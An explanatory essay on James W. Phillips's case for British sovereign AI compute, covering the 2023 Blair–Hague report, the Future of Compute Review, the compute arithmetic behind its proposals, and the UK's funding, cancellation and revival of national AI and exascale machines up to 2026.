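# James W. Phillips on UK sovereign compute and national AI infrastructure

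## Phillips and the British compute plans of 2023

James W. Phillips, a neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson on science and technology in 10 Downing Street, argues that the British state needs its own large-scale artificial intelligence (AI) capability, including computing power. Without it, he says, a government has to rely on a few private companies to explain what their most advanced systems can do, and is poorly placed to set rules for them. He co-wrote the most detailed version of this argument in *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), the report on AI that the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published under their joint names in June 2023.

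### From neuroscience to Downing Street

Phillips earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Cambridge and worked at Janelia, an American research campus known for giving scientists long-term freedom. According to a biography from RoRI, a research institute that studies how science works, he and others called in the *Telegraph* in 2018 for a British version of ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet.

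Phillips entered government through Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, who in January 2020 published a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits" to apply. Phillips already knew Cummings a little. He arrived at No 10 on 15 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, as he recalled in Statecraft's interview *How to Build the British ARPA*. He joined the Policy Unit, the prime minister's small group of subject advisers, and thinks he was the first person there to hold the science and technology brief. He stayed until September 2022, according to Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*.

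Covid testing took up much of the first year. Official policy accepted only tests as sensitive as PCR, the laboratory method. Phillips and his contacts argued that speed and scale mattered just as much, since a test that catches half of all cases, used on everybody, finds far more infections than a near-perfect test used on a few. By his own account, it took until July to get senior scientists and officials into one meeting, where they agreed almost at once. He attributes the delay to officials who could not judge a technical argument themselves and so relied on the existing advice. Macon-Cooney and colleagues made a similar complaint three years later in the Blair–Hague AI report, describing the people with experience of building advanced AI as "mostly based in private labs and definitely not in the Whitehall system".

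He also helped to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, but he told Statecraft that a UK ARPA "wasn't really our idea". People had been suggesting one for decades, he said, and it got through because Cummings made it a condition of joining the government in 2019 and the Conservative manifesto then promised £800 million for it. The team did contribute an unusual design. Most public bodies start from a business case, a document that fixes years ahead what the money will buy. ARIA's was close to empty, because the plan was to appoint good leaders and let them decide.

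Since leaving government, Phillips has held an honorary post at University College London and written on research policy and, increasingly, AI. He traces his interest in AI to his time at No 10. In the magazine article *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that researchers at technology companies had told his team they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was saying in public, and that some of them were frightened by it. He doesn't name the researchers, so his account is mainly evidence of what motivated him.

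### Compute, accelerators, training and inference

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and also the machines that supply it. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) defines the term more broadly to include memory, storage and networks, because a thousand processors cannot work on one problem unless data moves between them quickly.

An ordinary processor handles many kinds of task. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, mostly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, and most of those calculations can run at the same time. An accelerator is a chip suited to this parallel arithmetic. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made for video games. Macon-Cooney and colleagues date the GPU's arrival in AI to 2012 and AlexNet, an image-recognition network that depended on GPUs. The ideas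 behind neural networks were decades old by then but had largely gone out of favour.

To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs data through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until the output improves. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes very little compute, but serving millions of users takes a lot. So a country may have plenty of machines for running other people's models and still be unable to train a large one.

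According to the UK government review, the compute needed to train the largest machine-learning models grew about ten-billion-fold in roughly a decade, while the world's fastest supercomputer became 626 times faster. Macon-Cooney and colleagues call compute the main driver of progress at the frontier and estimate that the amount used doubles about every six months. At that rate it would grow about a million-fold in ten years, though they doubted that the trend would fully hold for so long. Such growth is a problem for a government buyer even over a short period, because the review expected a very large machine to take 18 months from contract to switch-on. A computer that matched the biggest training runs when the contract was signed would be at an eighth of the frontier when it opened.

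### Exascale and "AI exaflops"

Computer speed is usually measured in flops, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is roughly one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. A good smartphone runs at 10^12 flops. A petaflop is 10^15 flops and an exaflop is 10^18, and an exascale computer reaches at least one exaflop. The American machine Frontier did so in 2022. ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, then the most powerful public system in Britain, ran at about 20 petaflops, one fifty-sixth of Frontier's speed.

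These figures can be compared only if they refer to the same kind of arithmetic. A computer stores each number in a fixed set of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number only about three. A simulation of the climate or a jet engine runs in a very long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can grow into large ones. Scientific computing therefore relies on 64-bit numbers, as does the benchmark behind the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, which need less memory and simpler circuitry, so the same chip can process many more of them each second.

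Manufacturers and host institutions tend to quote the larger figure, often as "AI exaflops". The review gives the example of Leonardo, an Italian machine with 10 exaflops of "AI performance", which is 57 times its Top500 score of 175 petaflops. Isambard-AI, the Bristol cluster announced later in 2023, has likewise since been advertised at 21 AI exaflops. The University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023) promised a machine ten times as powerful as the country's fastest, ARCHER2. That would be about 200 petaflops, or a fifth of exascale.

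At the top end, scientific supercomputers and AI clusters are built mostly from the same parts. The Frontier supercomputer contains 37,888 GPUs, according to HPC-UK's *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023), and anyone allowed enough time on it could train a large AI model. The two kinds of machine differ in what their designers optimise for and in who gets to use them. A national supercomputer has to suit many kinds of user. ARCHER2 had about 4,000 users running hundreds of different applications on nodes built around conventional processors, and panels allocated the hours. An AI cluster is nearly all accelerators and runs software written for them, and its most demanding users want a large part of the machine to themselves for weeks. Moving work from a machine like ARCHER2 to an AI cluster is slow, because engineers have to rewrite much of the older scientific code before it can use accelerators.

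People in the field disagree about how much this matters. In *National Supercomputing* (2025), Mark Parsons describes AI as simply "an application of supercomputing" that uses the same technology. Parsons directs EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that runs ARCHER2 and that had worked towards an exascale machine for over a decade, so he had an interest in keeping the two causes together. The industry body techUK warned in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that some compute-heavy research does not suit the infrastructure preferred for AI, and that a policy written around AI could leave those researchers behind. Both can be right, because an exascale machine can do AI work, but training runs take up time that climate modellers could have used, and a cluster bought for AI may be of little use to them.

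### The Future of Compute Review and its money

In March 2023, British ministers had proposals for both kinds of machine. An independent panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, wrote the Future of Compute Review, which was launched in June 2022. The review found that Britain had been level with Japan in total computing performance in 2005, behind only the United States, but had fallen to tenth by November 2022, with 1.3 per cent of the world's capacity and no machine in the top 25.

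On AI the position was worse. Researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, a leading Nvidia accelerator of the time. The three sites listed in the UK government review had 984 in total. Leonardo alone had 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400 in 2022. In one of the review's cases, researchers at Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind had worked out a way to use neural networks in quantum chemistry. To train the networks they needed 850,000 GPU-hours, which they got from a German supercomputer. That would have taken up all 984 A100s at the three British sites for 36 days.

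Two of the panel's ten recommendations had the most influence on what followed. The first was to build a public exascale computer by 2026 in two stages. The first stage would provide at least 250 petaflops immediately, and the second would add compatible hardware to bring the total to one exaflop within two years. The panel chose stages partly to give scientists time to adapt their code and partly to limit the risk of spending everything on a new technology at once. The machine was to include accelerators and support AI as well as other work.

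The panel also proposed an AI Research Resource, a national facility with at least 3,000 top-grade accelerators, open to academic and commercial users by the summer of 2023. It based that number on what British academics already had, what competitors were buying and what a sizeable training run required. Its benchmarks were academic or semi-academic models such as BLOOM, which French researchers had trained on 384 A100s over four months. On 3,000 similar chips, that job would take a little over two weeks if the work divided up perfectly. This was generous by a university's standards, but the review noted that OpenAI was using 10,000 GPUs in 2020, and that Anthropic, another American AI company, thought the US public sector would need about 100,000 to compete with private laboratories.

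The review also made an early version of Phillips's argument, warning that without enough compute "the UK lacks the agency to steer the development of frontier AI". It also described the Alan Turing Institute's plans for a "sovereign" British language model. But the review had sized the new facility to keep researchers competitive, and giving the state real influence over frontier AI might require a much larger one. Phillips and his co-authors raised this problem in June, when they argued that the review's 2026 timetable was too slow and its figure of 3,000 too low.

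Days later, in the Budget of 15 March, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced around £900 million for an exascale computer and the AI Research Resource together, according to the UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023). The Budget announcement did not divide the total, but the government later put the AI facility's share at £100 million, which suggests about £800 million for exascale. A separate £100 million paid for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team on advanced AI that started work that spring. For comparison, the review put the cost of Frontier at about $600 million.

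The government had not yet firmly committed to this spending. In *ICT*, a parliamentary answer of 22 March, the minister George Freeman (2023) wrote that the investment was "subject to business case approval" and that he could not give a timetable until that process had finished. The largest computing project in the country was therefore going through the same procedure that ARIA's founders had worked to keep away from their agency.

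### What Phillips has written on the subject

There is less on record of Phillips's views on compute than his reputation might suggest, and most of it is joint work. The accelerator numbers and dates come from the Blair–Hague AI report, whose four named authors are Benedict Macon-Cooney, Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. Phillips's byline in the *Spectator* calls him "a lead author", but the report doesn't show who wrote the pages on compute. He also co-wrote a paper on democratic control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

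His solo writing has a different emphasis. In *Mind games*, Phillips asks for independent audits before companies release new models and raises the idea of an international laboratory. He discusses computing power as something governments might cap, and gives no figure for how much the state should own. The Spectator's *Should we fear AI?*, an edited conversation with the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about existential danger. The long Statecraft interview covers Covid, ARIA and the universities, and is more useful for understanding how he thinks a government should hire and take risks than what computers he thinks it should buy.

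## Phillips's case for large-scale public compute

The Blair–Hague AI report argues that a democratic state needs its own researchers and compute, on a scale that matters at the frontier of AI. According to the report, the most capable AI comes from ever larger amounts of compute, and only a few companies, most of them American, can afford it and the experts to use it. Competition gives those companies a reason to hurry, and a government can't regulate systems it doesn't understand or anticipate.

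### From scale to state capability

To show how much scale matters, Macon-Cooney and colleagues compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. By their figures, training GPT-4 took about 200 times as much compute. They expected training runs, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, to reach a billion dollars soon. But they cautioned that large language models might not lead to AGI, or might need new algorithms first, and that some of the value would come from small specialised models. In that case, a state that had spent heavily on big clusters would have overinvested in them.

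They were scathing about Britain's AI expertise, arguing that the country relied too much on one American-owned laboratory, Google DeepMind. Almost nobody in government could judge the work, so a minister who wanted to know what the next model might do would have had to ask the company building it. By their account, official advisers overlooked both the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the models themselves until ChatGPT was headline news. The latest AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, barely mentioned AGI or language models.

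The authors acknowledged that many of the leading companies had behaved "very responsibly", but worried that nothing obliged them to continue. They argued that companies in a race don't put safety first, and that a company that controlled advanced AI could become more powerful than the state.

The case depends mostly on a claim about regulation. "The government cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict," they wrote. Even well-qualified officials would face this problem, because nobody has a theory that predicts what a new model will be able to do, and developers keep discovering capabilities in models they have already built. A regulator therefore has to keep studying the newest systems rather than write its tests once and leave inspectors to apply them. They concluded that regulation and research had to be one programme. They thought the United States was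 neglecting this. In 2022 its government spent $1.73 billion on AI research outside defence, against $42 billion in today's money for NASA in one year at the height of the space race. A smaller country that built up public expertise first might help to set the rules.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the state needs large clusters to understand AI. A regulator can learn a good deal by running and probing a finished model, which takes far less compute than training one. The state does need to train models to invent kinds that are easier to interpret and control. The authors wanted it to do this, but they did not estimate how much compute it would take.

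### Phillips on the race between companies

Phillips set out the motive under his own name in the *Spectator* on 28 October 2023, a few days before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. He wrote that AI companies know the risks, but each fears becoming irrelevant if it slows down. The heads of all the major laboratories had signed a letter that year putting AI on a level with nuclear weapons as an extinction risk, but they hadn't slowed down. He also took their timetables seriously and thought their past predictions had usually been right, though he didn't list any. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expected some form of human-equivalent intelligence within a decade, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it in 2030 or 2031.

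Phillips was particularly bothered that companies preferred to assess their own models, with partners they had chosen, and only after building them. He thought this amounted to "marking their own homework" and did nothing to slow the race. With American politics paralysed and other countries short of expertise, he expected regulation to depend on the companies' goodwill. When superintelligence arrived (he wrote "when" rather than "if"), a few private firms would control both the technology and its oversight.

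One of his examples is weaker support for public compute than it looks. He cited an AI system that rediscovered banned chemical weapons and proposed 40,000 other toxic molecules within hours. The system was a drug-discovery program running on a company's own server, which shows that AI can be dangerous without a giant cluster. A policy focused on giant clusters would not cover systems like this.

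Despite the apparent contradiction, the cap on training compute that Phillips floated is compatible with a plan to multiply the state's own compute if public machines serve mainly to examine frontier models and the cap restrains whoever is advancing capabilities. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had made roughly this distinction in June, writing that a public laboratory should assess the frontier but not advance it without improvements in safety. Phillips doesn't discuss in the article how the two proposals fit together.

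### Thirty thousand accelerators

The Future of Compute Review had proposed 3,000 accelerators for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and an exascale computer by 2026. The joint report proposed 30,000 accelerators and exascale capacity within a year, using rented machines if necessary. *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a launch-day post by someone who had worked on the report, gave a tighter deadline of the end of 2023.

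The authors based the larger number on a comparison with OpenAI. They estimated that 3,000 accelerators were a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train a single model, so their target amounted to matching OpenAI's 2022 cluster. They didn't estimate what their own cluster would cost or specify a type of chip, although successive generations differ several-fold in speed.

Dominic Cummings, who had brought Phillips into No 10, wanted more compute. In March he had complained in *Snippets 10* that 3,000 GPUs was about 30 times too few. He suggested a taskforce to buy around 100,000 urgently, which he thought would give the government "some leverage". He had in mind bargaining power with the companies, while the joint report focused more on research and regulation.

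Renting suited Macon-Cooney and colleagues' general view of how governments should buy technology. They used the term "inflexibility discounts" for the savings officials often make by buying equipment outright or signing long contracts, and considered them a bad bargain when AI was changing so fast. Renting might also have spared the government the long wait between signing a contract and switching on a new machine. But it makes the state dependent on the provider, so rented capacity is a weaker form of sovereign compute unless the state can be sure of keeping it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues called for "sovereign" capability without insisting that the state own the hardware, and they expected the AIRR to be a public-private partnership.

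The facility was to provide models as well as chips. Qualified researchers would get access to frontier models through an API, which lets them use a model on someone else's machines without holding a copy. They would also get cloud credits and hosted open-source models, which a small team could adapt at little cost.

The authors estimated that the government was investing £200 million to £300 million a year in AI, just over 1 per cent of its research and development budget. They asked for additional resources "on the scale of HS2", the high-speed railway whose cost ran to tens of billions of pounds. The money was meant for scientific infrastructure, talent and research over several decades. A large proportion would go to AI, and computers would take only part of the total. To avoid a jump in the national debt, the money would have to come from other spending, but the authors didn't say which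 programmes should lose funding.

### What a six-month doubling does to a plan

The authors urge speed because they estimate that the compute used in frontier training doubles about every six months. At that rate, it doubles six times in three years, a 64-fold increase. A machine built to match the largest training runs of mid-2023 but opened in mid-2026 would have one sixty-fourth of the compute needed to match the largest runs at that time.

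Making a cluster larger gains less time than one might expect. With a doubling every six months, a tenfold increase is worth about 3.3 doublings, or roughly 20 months. After that, 30,000 accelerators would have the same relative standing that 3,000 had at the start. Opening a machine two years earlier is worth four doublings, equivalent to making it 16 times larger. On the paper's figures, then, bringing exascale forward from 2026 to 2024 mattered a little more than multiplying the AI cluster by ten.

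The same arithmetic explains why they wanted the government's AI taskforce to review the AIRR's size regularly. To keep its relative position, a cluster of 30,000 accelerators would have to quadruple in capacity every year, reaching the equivalent of 1.9 million 2023 chips by mid-2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the Moore's law rate they also use, the 2026 cluster would cost about 23 times as much as the original.

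The six-month estimate has held up well and was, if anything, cautious. In figures updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. At that rate, compute grows fivefold each year and 125-fold over three years, and the time gained from a tenfold larger cluster falls to about 17 months. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia accelerator that was replacing the A100 in 2023. The 30,000 accelerators that seemed ambitious in 2023 would be 2 per cent of that, even if all were H100s.

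Fast growth supports the case for urgency, but it also means that a state must spend more to meet the goal of staying near the frontier, and that each purchase goes out of date sooner. Older capabilities, meanwhile, become cheap. Macon-Cooney and colleagues note that, at the Moore's law rate, training a model of a given size would cost one thirty-second as much after ten years. A government content to stay a few years behind could therefore spend far less, but it would be studying systems that the companies had already surpassed.

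### Could the 2026 machine train one GPT-4?

Phillips and his co-authors wrote that the exascale computer planned for 2026 would let the entire British state train about one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so.

OpenAI didn't publish the amount of compute it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a likely figure of around 2×10^25 operations. An exascale machine performs 10^18 operations a second, so the training would take 2×10^7 seconds, or about 230 days, if the machine did nothing else and never idled. It is therefore fair to say that such a machine could train one GPT-4 in a year.

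The 230-day estimate is also too pessimistic about the hardware. Exascale refers to 64-bit arithmetic, and nobody trains language models that way. If the machine ran ten times faster on 16-bit numbers, a plausible ratio for a computer built from GPUs, the 230 days would shrink to 23. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of a machine's theoretical speed, which brings the total to between six and ten weeks. A dedicated exascale computer could have trained several GPT-4s a year, but the paper was right that many other uses would share the machine.

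The extra accelerators would have allowed the AIRR to train a model comparable to GPT-4 in a useful time. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 3,000 of them could perform just under 10^18 a second. Working at a third of that speed, they would take about two years to train a GPT-4, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. With 30,000, training would take about two and a half months. The smaller AIRR could still support a great deal of university research.

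GPT-4 is now a historical point of comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 operations to train, 25 times as many as GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about one every day and a half. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

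Macon-Cooney and colleagues supported their comparison between the British state and GPT-4 by citing Epoch AI's trend data and a paper Phillips had co-written, *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership*. The paper and a follow-up, *Responses to comments on our democratic control of AGI paper*, are on his Substack newsletter.

### Conditions on the use of compute

A large public cluster could help its users build something dangerous. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) supported the proposed AIRR but called the review's limited treatment of this danger a missed opportunity. It found only a short paragraph in the review on the new risks of compute-heavy AI and no practical recommendation for dealing with them. Its five authors came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a think tank on extreme risks), the Centre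 for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and OpenAI.

They also explained why compute is convenient to regulate. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, the hardware is centralised, hard to duplicate and easy to count, so a government can watch the few projects that use enormous amounts of compute and leave the rest alone.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues adopted Whittlestone and colleagues' main proposals almost unchanged. Under tiered access, a researcher who wanted a modest allocation on the AIRR would face few demands, while a team that wanted a large share would have to accept outside scrutiny and show that it was using the machine responsibly. Neither group defined the tiers. Since tiered access would cover only public machines, both groups also wanted private compute providers to run "know your customer" checks on their largest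 AI users, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Whittlestone and colleagues expected these checks to affect only a handful of customers.

Developers would also be required, or at least encouraged, to report very large training runs. Whittlestone and colleagues raised the possibility of introducing licences later. The joint report left licences out and added reporting by providers that help run models for large numbers of users. It suggested GPT-4's training compute as a possible threshold. Almost nobody had reached that level in 2023, but it is now far below the frontier. Such a threshold needs regular revision, as does the size of the cluster.

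Whittlestone and colleagues also proposed API access, which partly weakens the case for a bigger AIRR. One purpose of public compute, they argued, is to let academics scrutinise frontier models, and access to models that companies have already trained may achieve that more directly. The joint report asked for both. API access is much cheaper than a cluster, but unless the law compels it, it lasts only as long as the company agrees, and the joint report sought to avoid relying on companies' good behaviour.

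### Sentinel and the rule against small laboratories

The plan centred on Sentinel, its placeholder name for a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI. Staff would invent ways to examine and contain the most capable models, and would keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train future models on them. They would advise Britain and its partners on likely developments, such as whether superintelligent systems would arrive within two years. They would also look for alternatives to large language models that were easier to interpret, which companies had little commercial reason to seek.

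Companies might at first hand over their code and model details voluntarily, perhaps in return for access to public data, and later because international law required it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues hoped Sentinel would grow into the research arm of an international regulator within five years. They compared it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted Britain to start at once, without waiting for allies to agree, and invite them to join.

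The authors attached conditions and expected the laboratory to fail if the government ignored them. They said it needed tight security, a technical leader such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory, and freedoms like those of ARIA, the research agency that Phillips had helped to set up. It also needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and they gave DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference. They wrote that it is "better not to fund something at all" than to fund it too thinly to be globally relevant.

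The report doesn't spell out the reasoning, but the doubling figures suggest it. A laboratory that can work only with models from several years ago will give ministers outdated advice, and having one may persuade them that they have dealt with the problem. The report also doesn't estimate how much compute a regulator would need. Its best-known figure, 30,000 accelerators, was for the AIRR, which academics, start-ups and government would share, and there was no separate figure for Sentinel.

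Some of the authors' own evidence also counts against such a strict rule. They wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work and redirect the money. To show that the institute's failings weren't only due to funding, they pointed to EleutherAI, an open-source group, and Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, which had both done important work on relatively low budgets. Mila ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers in an analysis that one of the four authors had helped to carry out. This suggests that a public laboratory can matter internationally without DeepMind's budget, although the authors admitted that the measure was limited, and citations don't show that an institute could examine a secret frontier model. The rule also leaves no room for a modest body that only tests other people's models, which would need good staff and legal access more than £1 billion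 a year.

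## What governments built, cancelled and revived

In June 2023, an investor who spoke at a panel marking the launch of Phillips and his co-authors' report shared their view that the government's compute plans were too small and too slow. In Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, the investor wrote that some company laboratories already had ten times the 3,000 GPUs planned for the AIRR, and that the private sector already had exascale machines. The investor wanted much more public compute despite having little patience with talk of human extinction, which Phillips took seriously.

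The investor's notes also include a price, which the joint report does not. Anthropic had suggested that the US government spend $4 billion over three years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or $40,000 per GPU. At that price, the joint report's 30,000 accelerators would have cost $1.2 billion, a little under £1 billion at the time. In March, Hunt had announced about £900 million for the AIRR and the exascale computer together.

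### Tripled in 2023, cut in 2024

On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, ministers raised the AIRR's budget from £100 million to £300 million. UKRI, the main public research funder, said in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* that the money was for two clusters. Dawn, in Cambridge, would have over 1,000 Intel GPUs and be fully running by the end of the year. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, would have over 5,000 GPUs and open in summer 2024. The total was about twice what the Future of Compute Review had recommended and a fifth of what the joint report proposed. In its Autumn Statement later that month, the government pledged another £500 million for the AIRR.

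Labour won the July 2024 election and within a month withdrew that £500 million, along with the £800 million meant for an exascale computer at Edinburgh. Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* (2024) reported that the government blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". These were part of a £22 billion shortfall that the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the Conservatives had left. Edinburgh had already built a £31 million facility to house the machine, according to Times Higher Education.

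Labour and the Conservatives then argued over whether there had ever been money for the project. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee in November that it "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had allocated nothing to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle: Edinburgh supercomputer ‘did not exist’ without funding* (2024). His Conservative counterpart, Andrew Griffith, had replied to the same charge in August. In TechRadar's *UK government cancels £1bn AI investment plan*, Griffith said officials had told ministers before the election that the department would probably underspend that year's budget. In Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut*, he accused Labour of "lower ambitions" for technology.

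Kyle had the stronger case on the accounting. George Freeman had told Parliament in March 2023 that the investment still needed an approved business case. John Womersley, a former research council head who was advising Edinburgh, told Times Higher Education that people there knew the project "wasn't nailed down", though they expected it to go ahead. An underspend in one year wouldn't have paid for a computer costing £800 million over several years. But the new government didn't have to drop the machine just because the previous one had failed to fund it, and ten months later the same ministers found most of the money.

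The cut also showed a weakness in relying on a national machine. According to Womersley, Britain had stayed out of Europe's exascale project partly because its own computer, even a less advanced one, would guarantee access to the whole machine. When the Treasury withdrew the funding, researchers had neither the national computer nor an established place in the European project.

### Isambard-AI opens

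Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025, a year later than planned, although researchers had been using many of the AIRR's new chips for about six months under an early-access scheme. Published accounts give it either 5,280 chips or about 5,400. The lower figure covers only the main system, and adding the 168 chips in Bristol's earlier pilot system brings the total to 5,448.

Each chip is an Nvidia GH200, which combines a conventional processor with a GPU of the H100 generation. The GPU performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second, about three times as many as an A100, so Isambard-AI has the power of about 17,000 A100s. By number of chips, it reached less than a fifth of the joint report's target of 30,000. If that target was in A100s, it reached more than half, a year or two after the target date. Working at a third of its theoretical speed, Isambard-AI could train a model like GPT-4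 in a little over four months and one like Grok 4 in nearly nine years.

According to slides by Alam (2025), a member of the Bristol team, the whole installation cost over £200 million, including the data centre and cooling, and total investment over five years was more than £300 million. The first figure gives a purchase price of about £37,000 a chip. At this price, 30,000 chips would have cost £1.1 billion, close to the estimate based on Anthropic's figures. The £500 million that Labour withdrew could have bought about 13,000 more chips, bringing the AIRR to nearly 20,000.

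Isambard-AI was a large improvement for British science, though it was far short of exascale. In November 2022 the UK had no computer in the world's top 25, and three years later Isambard-AI ranked 11th, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

### The Edinburgh revival and the Compute Roadmap

The government revived Edinburgh's supercomputer in the June 2025 Spending Review, with up to £750 million in funding. According to the *UK Compute Roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in July 2025, the new machine will replace ARCHER2 and is due to start work in 2027. It is mainly for modelling and simulation but will also run AI.

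DSIT projected a capacity that would have put the machine among the five fastest in the world in mid-2025, but did not call it an exascale computer. On the Top500 list of June 2025, only the top three machines exceeded one exaflop, and the fifth, Microsoft's Eagle, reached 0.56. A machine could therefore match DSIT's projection with little more than half the performance of the one that Labour cancelled.

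The Roadmap also set a target of increasing the AIRR's capacity twentyfold, from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. The 2030 capacity would be equivalent to about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips. Isambard-AI cost roughly £9.5 million per AI exaflop, while the planned spending works out at about £2.5 million, so the price per exaflop has to fall by nearly three-quarters.

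A fall of that size is plausible if most of the buying happens late. At the Moore's law rate that Macon-Cooney and colleagues used, the price of computing falls by three-quarters in four years, and DSIT expects annual spending to build up, passing £300 million in 2029. Buying later gets more chips for the money, but the joint report recommended the opposite. Some of the growth could also come from measuring speed at a lower precision. Isambard-AI's 21 AI exaflops refer to 8-bit arithmetic, and newer chips have a 4-bit mode with a higher headline speed. DSIT's explanation of the unit doesn't mention precision.

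The Roadmap resembles the joint report more in design than in speed. The AIRR will combine dedicated supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, and private partners may build and operate some of it. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, will get guaranteed computing time for its evaluations. DSIT also wants to make "big bets" on large research programmes and avoid spreading capacity thinly. It promised multi-year budgets and regular replacement of old machines to prevent further funding gaps. At the time, most public research computers were within 18 months of the end of their working lives.

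### A second £750 million machine

The government announced an expansion of the Cambridge site in January 2026. By June a machine called Zenith had joined Dawn there, according to DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The plan promised over £1.1 billion of public and private investment, including £750 million for one new supercomputer.

The new £750 million computer is separate from Edinburgh's, though the price makes them easy to confuse. Edinburgh's machine is a national service for science as a whole, due in 2027. The new one belongs to the AIRR and is due to go live in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. It will combine several kinds of chip and might later include quantum computers. The £750 million may overlap with the £1 billion or more that the Roadmap had already promised for the AIRR, so adding the two could count some of the money twice.

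The new machine is partly a way to support British chip companies. DSIT set aside £400 million of its budget for specialised chips. Of this, £150 million is an advance market commitment for inference chips, which is a promise, made before the chips are ready for sale, to buy them if they meet the buyer's requirements. The department hopes that a large first customer will help firms such as Fractile and Olix attract investors and sell abroad.

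Macon-Cooney and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023. They doubted that Britain should rely entirely on imported chips, and asked for a review of whether to subsidise domestic ones "even if resulting chips are not at the cutting edge". They also wanted a purchasing agency with a high tolerance for failure. But buying unproven chips does less to meet their main demand, which was for a lot of compute quickly. If frontier compute keeps doubling every six months, it will have grown 256-fold between the announcement of the new machine and its opening.

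Keir Starmer's government produced the Hardware Plan, and Andy Burnham has since replaced him as prime minister. The title of an opinion article by Giacomelli (2026), *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, implies that the department behind both plans no longer exists. It is unclear whether Burnham's ministers have confirmed, cut or delayed the Edinburgh and AIRR budgets, which are mostly unspent.

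Ministers are under pressure to do more. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, called for an AI sovereignty plan (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Starmer had announced a "sovereign compute strategy" only four months earlier (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*). The council evidently didn't think this was enough, and warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

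### The record against the demands of 2023

| Date | Accelerators for the AIRR | Exascale computer | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023: joint report's demands | 30,000 | Within a year, rented if necessary | No figure for compute |
| November 2023 | Over 6,000 planned | Planned for 2026 | £300m for the AIRR, then £500m more; £800m for exascale |
| August 2024 | Expansion cancelled | Cancelled | £1.3bn withdrawn |
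| June–July 2025 | 5,448 in Isambard-AI; twentyfold growth in capacity by 2030 | Edinburgh machine due in 2027, not described as exascale | Over £1bn for the AIRR; up to £750m for Edinburgh |
| January–June 2026 | Zenith added; mixed-chip machine due in 2030 | No new date | £750m for the mixed-chip machine |

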